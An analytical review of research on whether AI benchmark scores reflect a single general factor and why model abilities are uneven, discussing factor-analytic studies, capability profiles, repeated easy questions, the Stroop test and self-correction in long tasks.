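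Part of this difference comes from the tests. People get tired, so their tests are short and somewhat unreliable, while half of the tests for the models had 300 questions or more. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The models' tests also covered a narrow range of abilities. None were spatial, and the three measures of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor (reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics) but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

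Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single general factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten standard tests. They also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' combined scores on these correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard tests. But scores on the picture version of one test, a puzzle about completing a pattern of shapes, correlated with those averages at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but a set of tests with more puzzles of this type might well have a weaker general factor.

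Two other analyses used very different samples. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed thousands of open models on one collection of reasoning tasks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed leading models and included agent tasks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
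| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72%, counting only variation the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 with complete scores | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 with complete scores | 12 | 79.4% |

Researchers agree much less about the factors beneath the general one. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, a 2023 study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, found three factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this result with Ilić and Gignac's single factor. A later study of 60 models found eight. The count depends partly on the choice of tests and the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to keep.

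### Is the factor just model size?

Larger models tend to do better at everything, so the general factor might mainly reflect the number of parameters. Kearns found that a model's size explained 47 percent of the variation in its score on the dominant factor, and concluded that the factor was a proxy for size. In a new statistical model that took size into account, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation.

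The break-up doesn't support that conclusion, because the new model both added size and rescaled the test scores, using an S-shaped curve to allow for lucky guesses and for scores near the maximum. When Kearns fitted a version with the rescaling but without size, the factors' shares were 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the rescaling evidently caused most of the break-up.

A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more informative. When Kearns subtracted the score that a model's size predicted on each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained. Even if size explained all of it, we still wouldn't know whether the extra parameters strengthen one shared capacity or give a model room for more separate skills.

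### Has the factor begun to break up?

Krakauer examines how the factor has changed over time, using published scores on 14 tests for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42 percent of the possible scores exist. All 28 correlations between tests with enough data were positive. Nineteen models had complete scores on five tests, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation in these scores, or 77 percent after Krakauer subtracted each test's upward trend over time.

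Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out the science test:

| Period | What was new | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Early scaling | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large models built to a common recipe | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | More competing developers, mixtures of experts | 7 | 80% |
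| From September 2024 | Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 64% |

On Krakauer's reading, the general factor was strongest when every developer was training larger models on more data, and it weakened as developers began to specialise. Models also began to use code interpreters and search engines for procedural work, which freed capacity for problems that require broad knowledge. The general factor would then mask a growing set of specialisms. Krakauer compares the result to Minsky's society of mind.

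Besides the falling percentages, three other findings support this. With the first component removed, competition mathematics still correlated with science (0.59) and arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests a reasoning group and an execution group. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, as if gains in one ability came with losses in another. The mix of tests that defined the first component also shifted by an angle of 6.4 degrees when the model DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample.

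The samples are too small to support most of this. The fall to 64 percent is based on four models and four tests, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few for a significance test. In every case large enough to check, the analysis kept one factor and rejected a second. The shift with DeepSeek V3 also comes mostly from one model, since removing it from the full sample turns the component by 5.6 degrees.

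The fall from 92 to 80 percent is based on a comparison of eight models with seven. Krakauer argues that the models within each period are too close in age for general progress to affect the result. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, so newer models had more time in the earlier period to overtake older ones on every test at once. High scores may also have contributed to the fall. As leading models approach the maximum on a test, the remaining differences between them are small and partly accidental, which weakens the correlation between tests.

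Most of the negative correlations come from the arithmetic. Removing the first component is roughly the same as subtracting each model's average, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. In the table of five invented models, this would leave every pair of tests correlated at −0.5. With K equally weighted tests that vary equally once the component is gone, the average correlation must be −1/(K − 1). For five tests that is −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. Correlations between particular pairs of tests could still be informative, but they aren't stable. The correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

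The claim about tools goes furthest beyond the data. As Krakauer points out, these tests were designed for models working without tools, so the scores can't show what happens when a model hands part of its work to a tool. Growing specialisation is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it requires more models, along with tasks that require tools.

### Adding agent tasks

Zhu's data come from a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Four of the twelve tests stand in for paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench covers agents working through a command line, and two tests from the τ-Bench family cover conversational agents that use tools. Each entry is a model at one level of reasoning effort, and 96 entries had scores on all twelve tests.

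These four work tests correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. We would expect a clearer separation if tool use were splitting general ability apart. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu also compared the results with random tables of the same size to find which factors were stronger than chance would produce. Only one was, as the second factor had a strength of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57.

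Some results hint at something beyond a single general ability. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four work tests grouped together loosely, and the factors correlated strongly with one another. Zhu also hid one work test at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. But the plain average did better under prediction methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions for the academic tests, so the extra information isn't specific to agent work.

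Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second component in benchmark scores, beyond general capability, though its significance was borderline. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics, a combination common among Anthropic's Claude models. The component could reflect one company's priorities as easily as a division between kinds of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of capability, also notes that one model may be better than another at coding but worse at combining text and images. It finds that the single number still predicts test scores well.

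### How a factor could arise without integration

The simplest reason scores might rise together, even if the skills share nothing inside the network, is that developers improve everything at once, as the richer makers of research assistants did when they bought both better retrievers and better models. Release date is a partial measure of this. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, the first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation the tests share, and 59.6 percent after adjusting for release date, but the uncertainty range included no fall at all.

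Later models may have more of some general capacity, and subtracting the effect of release dates would remove that difference along with the effect of bigger budgets. The adjustment also leaves in differences between rich and poor developers that release models in the same month.

Shared training data could also make abilities rise and fall together. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which include explanations of law, medicine and algebra. A model that learns more from this text will know more about all three. Developers also know which tests their models will face and can prepare them for several at once.

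Saturated tests can strengthen a factor as well as weaken it. Suppose old models score about 20 percent on two tests and new models score about 95 percent. Each test then mostly separates old models from new ones, so scores on the two tests will correlate almost perfectly, whatever the tests measure. Among the new models alone, however, the correlation could be close to zero.

Related models are another problem. A leaderboard may list dozens of variants of one original, and treating them as independent makes a sample look more informative than it is. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates, which they identified partly by comparing names, but they got much the same results from two larger samples. When Zhu kept only one entry per base model, the first factor became stronger. Duplicates therefore don't seem to have created the factor in either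 study, but they are a good reason to distrust narrow margins of error.

Random error is unlikely to explain why AI test scores rise and fall together. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes substantial measurement noise in leaderboard scores. Noise that affects each test separately lowers the correlations between tests, so it would make a general factor look weaker than it is. Only error that several tests share can raise those correlations, as when the tests use a multiple-choice format that some models handle badly.

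### What a comparison of models can reveal about one of them

Faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But a typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes, so the correlation across typists can't be used to predict how one typist's mistakes change with speed. The general factor in AI likewise describes differences between models. It suggests that a model with high scores on eleven tests will probably do well on a twelfth, at least if the twelfth resembles tests already in the set. It doesn't show that one mechanism inside the model produced all twelve scores.

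A strong general factor can coexist with serious gaps in a model's abilities, because a weakness that every model shares lowers the average score on a test without affecting its correlations with other tests. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of AI systems and found that their profiles had broadly the same shape but differed in overall level. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities in most systems, and planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest.

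Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers can measure how general a model is without assuming any inner trait called intelligence. They order tasks by difficulty and look at how a model's success drops as the tasks get harder. A model that solves nearly everything up to some level and little beyond it counts as more general than one with the same average that solves some very hard tasks and fails some easy ones. Unlike the general factor, this measure can describe an individual model, but neither shows how a model does the tasks.

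To learn about the inside of a model, researchers have to change something in it and see which abilities change. Zhu's leaderboard allows a mild version of this experiment because it lists the same base model at several levels of reasoning effort. If extra effort raised scores most on the tests most closely tied to the general factor, something the model does while reasoning would be a plausible contributor to that factor. If it raised mathematics scores but left factual recall scores unchanged, the link between those two tests would need another explanation.

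Ablation is a more direct method. If there is a single shared capacity, disabling some set of neurons should lower every score. The ablations by Han and colleagues mostly hurt performance within one domain, which looks more like Thomson's many processes than Spearman's single capacity. However, disrupting a larger set of neurons also hurt other domains. Nobody has yet checked whether the tests most affected by such damage are also the ones most closely tied to the general factor.

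## What uneven abilities show about integration

A strong general factor is compatible with models that can prove new theorems but miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. This combination seems strange because people who can prove new theorems can nearly always count mugs. Critics often take it as a sign that a model is a collection of unconnected skills, but uneven abilities can also have causes unrelated to how a system's parts are connected.

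A model's abilities might be uneven because it lacks a faculty, or because it has the faculty but fails to use it when another task calls for it. Its training might also have covered some kinds of problem much more thoroughly than others. Or its abilities might only seem uneven because we rank tasks by how hard people find them, which need not match how hard they are for a machine. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) makes the related complaint that benchmarking AI with tests of human ability is misleading.

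The explanations lead to different expectations about tasks that the model has never seen:

| If the cause is | On new tasks, the model should |
|---|---|
| A missing faculty | Fail whenever the task needs it, in any format and on every attempt |
| A faculty that other parts can't reach | Succeed when a question asks for it directly, but fail when a larger task needs it without saying so |
| Uneven training | Do well on tasks that resemble its training data, whether people find them easy or hard |
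| Human expectations | Fail in ways that look random to people but follow a pattern once someone measures what each task demands |

These explanations can overlap, since uneven training could be the reason why a faculty is missing or hard to reach.

### Scores for ten abilities

The best-known attempt to assess a model's full range of abilities is *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at each. To make this measurable, they took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. They made each ability worth ten points and described tasks that test the narrower skills within it.

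| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights and a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
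| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Say which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

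Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The missing-faculty explanation fits this result well. A deployed model's weights don't change, so rewording the question can't make them store yesterday's conversation.

It fits the working-memory score less well. GPT-5 got full marks for holding and rearranging text, but only one point out of four for images and none out of two for sounds. A psychologist who saw a person score four out of ten might suspect a poor working memory. In GPT-5, the low score mostly reflects trouble with pictures and sound, so the human category of working memory groups together abilities that differ widely in the machine.

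The total also depends on weighting every ability equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is only one possible choice. They warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still be badly impaired if it scored zero for memory storage. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

The scores stop at GPT-5, and parts of the profile have probably changed since. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of four for avoiding made-up facts, but some later models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, rarely guess. Memory storage is harder to rescore because the result depends on whether a notes file counts as part of the system.

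### When one strength covers for another

Hendrycks and colleagues would be reluctant to count the notes file. They call it a *capability contortion* when a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness. One example is putting an entire codebase in the context window because the model can't learn it permanently. Another is giving the model a search tool because it can't reliably recall what it knows. They argue that these workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability".

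Hendrycks and colleagues think long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and won't be enough for work that builds up over weeks. This objection isn't really about where the information is kept, so it conflicts less directly than it looks with Clark and Chalmers, who counted Otto's notebook as part of his memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a separate part, such as a small set of extra weights that experience keeps adjusting. They could therefore accept a mind made of modules, provided that its experiences change what it knows.

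Whether a workaround is an illusion depends on what happens when the task gets longer. Suppose a client tells an accounting agent in March that her business has moved its year-end from December to June, and in October asks it to "prepare the annual accounts". Retrieval may miss the earlier message, but a human accountant with a bad memory has the same problem and solves it with a calendar. If the agent's scaffold stores the new date where every later task will use it, the workaround serves as memory in this case, though it may not help with things nobody thought to write down.

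Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power. The contortions are a reason to doubt the comparison, because a model with no lasting memory can still do a good deal with a million tokens of context, whereas better spark plugs won't run an engine whose fuel pump is broken.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

A model that lacks a faculty should fail every time a question requires it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check this, because it tests whether models get easy questions right repeatedly. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

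The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. They scored 100 percent when they needed to succeed only once in four tries within a group, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The leading models therefore seem to have the abilities these questions require but sometimes fail to use them.

A model that makes random errors on 3 percent of its answers will get four in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time (0.97⁴ = 0.885), so repetition alone could explain most of the drop to 86 percent. The drop is still a serious problem for someone who wants to automate a task, but it could reflect only occasional random errors rather than how a mind is organised.

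Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A plausible reason is that the vision encoder sometimes fails to pass on a detail, such as the colour of one letter, and the language model can't recover it by thinking longer. That would be a fault in the connection between two parts, which is closer to what critics of compound systems have in mind.

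Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate question to five models available in May and June 2026, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If each model has a 1 percent chance of error on each attempt, a question has an 18 percent chance of being kept (1 − 0.99²⁰). At 5 percent, the chance is 64 percent. The test therefore contains few of the easy questions that models almost never miss, and its scores will exaggerate how often models fail at easy things in general.

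Reviewers also kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd, so the test can't show that absurd failures are typical. Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, used a stricter filter. According to the University of Sydney, its developers rejected any question a leading model could already answer, which is why the first scores were so low. Comparisons between conditions on the same questions, such as one try against several, are more reliable than the scores.

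### Predicting failure from what a task demands

Failures that look random might follow a pattern that human intuition misses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* looks for one by describing the questions as carefully as the models. It draws an analogy with the high jump, where knowing that an athlete clears 85 percent of her jumps is of little use without the height of the bar, but an athlete who can clear two metres will predictably fail at three.

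The study defined 18 capabilities and a scale for each, from 0 (the task doesn't need it) to 5 (very demanding). A language model then used these scales to rate questions from existing benchmarks. With the questions rated, a system's right and wrong answers show roughly the level of demand at which it starts to fail. Using this method, the study found that most of its six systems share the same weak areas, such as planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects.

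These weaknesses recur across model families, so they are unlikely to come from one company's training alone. They could still come from training, since developers use much of the same text, and that text rarely describes where an object went when nobody was looking.

The scale is based on human ability. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, and only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand. A system described as "strong at factual memory and weak at tracking objects" is therefore strong and weak compared with the range found among humans. If the levels instead reflected how many language models could meet a demand, people would have the uneven profile, strong at tracking objects and weak at factual memory.

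### Unevenness inside a single network

A system can have uneven abilities without having separate faculties. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, only to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The network learned from a million solutions that a program had produced for randomly scrambled boards. It then solved 99.9 percent of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with the exact moves the program would have made.

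Bhatia next gave it a board that was one move from completion. It made a few moves, then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, and it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

The reason is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training examples would probably include none. The failure closely fits the uneven-training explanation, which also predicts that adding nearly solved boards to the training data should fix it.

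The case also resembles a faculty that other parts can't access. In a normal game, the network produced a token meaning that the puzzle was solved at the right moment. So it could respond correctly to a finished board, or at least to the end of a familiar sequence of moves, but not when the same board appeared at the start. Berglund and colleagues similarly found that models could recall some facts only in the order they had learned them. A network with no separate modules can therefore still hold information that affects some of its behaviour but not the rest.

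Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a mathematical account of how scattered knowledge produces scattered errors. Imagine all possible tasks along a line. The model knows the right answer at certain points and has to estimate between them, and the right answer varies from point to point like a random walk. For a task at x, between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

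σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. That maximum is 0.5 for a gap 2 units long and 2 for a gap 8 units long.

Users also meet the long gaps more often than an average would suggest. Gans describes a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the distance on the long ones, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80 percent of the distance on the longer spans. If AI works like this, bigger models will make fewer mistakes without becoming more even. Gans assumes the random gaps instead of finding them in a real model, so the argument shows only what is possible, but that is enough to show that unevenness alone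 can't be evidence of separate parts.

### Whether models notice their own mistakes

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, also attribute the gaps to training data, but they think the gaps are systematic. Text records what people did but rarely how they monitored themselves while doing it. A published proof, for example, leaves out the point where its author sensed that something was wrong and started again. They expect models to be weak at whatever the record leaves out, and they focus particularly on metacognition (monitoring and correcting one's own performance) and cognitive flexibility, which includes dropping a strategy that isn't working.

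Their main example is a request for a web application in which the user practises three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. Leading models from late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of good code for the board and its draggable pieces, but usually filled it with impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had already loaded a chess library that could have caught such errors, but didn't use it to check the positions. The necessary ability was available but wasn't used in the larger task, as the second row of the table of explanations predicts.

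Mineault and colleagues look for the same weakness in data on long tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute, its success falls exponentially with the length of the task. The length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, divided by the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time, is then

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

GPT-3 was close to this value. Models from GPT-4 onwards have had a ratio of about 0.2, and people have a ratio of about 0.04. A low ratio means that success drops early and then levels off, so people who fail some short tasks can still finish very long ones. Mineault and colleagues attribute this to people noticing and repairing their mistakes. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, the task length at which models succeed half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240, but the ratio, and so the shape of the decline,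 hardly changed.

However, the ratio measures self-correction only indirectly. It will also fall if some workers are stronger than others, or if some tasks suit them better, even if nobody corrects a mistake. And models don't have to learn self-monitoring from human records. Reinforcement learning could have taught GPT-6 Astra to check its predictions, as it did when it wrote a program to compare them with what happened in a game. Mineault and colleagues want developers to train models on eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain recordings. If their diagnosis is right, this training should improve self-correction even on tasks quite unlike those recorded.

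### The Stroop test in the news

*AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* (Allan, 2026) appeared on the technology site TechRadar in June. In the Stroop test, people see colour names in mismatched ink, such as the word "red" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. Psychologists use the test to measure executive control because people read the word automatically and have to suppress that response.

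The story came from *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025), a preprint from March 2025 that was later published in PNAS Nexus. The models saw whole lists of words in an image. According to the journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the ink colours correctly in lists of five mismatched words, 57 percent in lists of ten and 15 percent in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to twenty words and then fell to 24 percent at forty, whereas people stay accurate on long lists.

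Both models were about two years old when the story ran. Digital Today reports that the researchers also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found limited improvement, though by then these models were also well behind the leading ones. Patel and colleagues concluded that the transformer's attention lacks executive control.

Other versions of the test don't support such a broad conclusion. *Logical subspace in LLMs* described each word and its ink color in a sentence, one item at a time, and neither model it tested made any errors. *CogBattery* (2026) compared a larger set of models with people. When the word and ink color didn't match, the models gave the word instead of the color 37.6 percent of the time, against 4.2 percent for people. That gap of 33 percentage points fell to about 9 when only models with at least 27 billion parameters were counted. On a go/no-go task,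 which also tests holding back a response, none of those larger models made a false alarm, while people made them 21 percent of the time.

A transformer that fundamentally lacked executive control should do badly on all of these. The long lists in an image also require a model to match dozens of colours to dozens of positions, which is difficult for reasons unrelated to executive control. Testing the model on forty plain coloured squares would help separate the two problems. A model that matches colours to the wrong positions there has a problem with vision, while one that fails only when words replace the squares has trouble suppressing its tendency to read them.

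### Uneven abilities in people

People can have very uneven abilities too. Kim Peek, the American savant who inspired the film *Rain Man*, could recall the contents of thousands of books but had difficulty buttoning his shirt. Henry Molaison's amnesia left his reasoning intact. Nobody concludes that such a person has no mind, or that his abilities don't work together.

Brain damage can also produce failures that closely resemble a model's. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who fall back on habit and neglect what someone has just asked them to do. When they try to reach a new destination, they often end up at a familiar one. A model that reads the word "red" aloud instead of naming its blue ink is making a similar mistake. But the patients lost a capacity they once had, while the model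 may never have had much practice. Only a failure caused by lack of practice should disappear with ordinary training examples.

A single test can mislead even about a person, and a headline about one test of a language model deserves at least as much caution. *Effects of Cerebellar Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* reports on Mr. G., a bilingual man who was gradually losing his language. On a task where he had to ignore distracting arrows, conflicting arrows slowed him by 76 milliseconds, compared with 126 for a group of healthy bilinguals. On the Stroop test, he scored only at the 16th percentile. His doctors judged his self-control to be intact, but someone who had seen only the Stroop result might have concluded that it was impaired.

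An important difference between human and model ability profiles is that most healthy adults share a minimum set of basic abilities. An employer can assume that a new accountant would notice a fire in the office, but someone using a model has to check for each such ability.

### How long a named weakness lasts

Lists of things AI can't do have become outdated. In July 2023, *Nature* published *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* (Biever, 2023). *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* gave models tests that doctors use on patients with frontal-lobe damage. GPT-3.5 struggled to estimate quantities that people judge from common knowledge, but GPT-4 was already within the normal human range.

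SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles on which nine people averaged 83.7 percent. Its website used to call it the place "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", but the team crossed out "Still Surpasses" after Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that models have also passed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. It adds that the figure of 100 percent often given for people means only that at least two people solved each task at least in part. Models have also passed the human baseline on the newer ARC-AGI-3 games, at least when the scaffold preserves the model's reasoning.

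A common argument infers from a model's failure at a task that the model lacks the faculty for it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* is an example. Its evidence includes models up to GPT-4o that couldn't stick to an instruction to ask only one question at a time. If a failure proves that an architecture lacks something essential, it shouldn't disappear when developers train a larger model of much the same design. Each time one does, the inference becomes harder to defend.

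Fixing a weakness doesn't prove that a system is integrated, though, because developers can train a model on the kind of problem that the last one was known to fail. Bhatia's network could learn from extra examples to finish a nearly solved board and still fail on another kind of board that its training left out. Success counts as evidence of integration only on problems that nobody had singled out when the model was trained.

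Arguments based on how AI systems are designed have held up better than arguments based on a list of their failures. A model with fixed weights can't store new experience in them, however well it scores on tests. That would require a change of design, such as the adjustable weights that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

The weaknesses users now report are also harder to test for. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), an entrepreneurship professor, writes that unevenness is "no longer about simple errors", although Humanity's First Exam still found some in pictures. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a famously difficult 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden into something enjoyable. The model researched and built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was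 a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them on its own.

Mollick isn't sure whether this was poor taste, a lack of self-criticism or a vague request. One could find out by asking a fresh copy of the model to review the site as a bored student would. If it spotted the tedium immediately, the model had the judgement all along but didn't use it when building the site.
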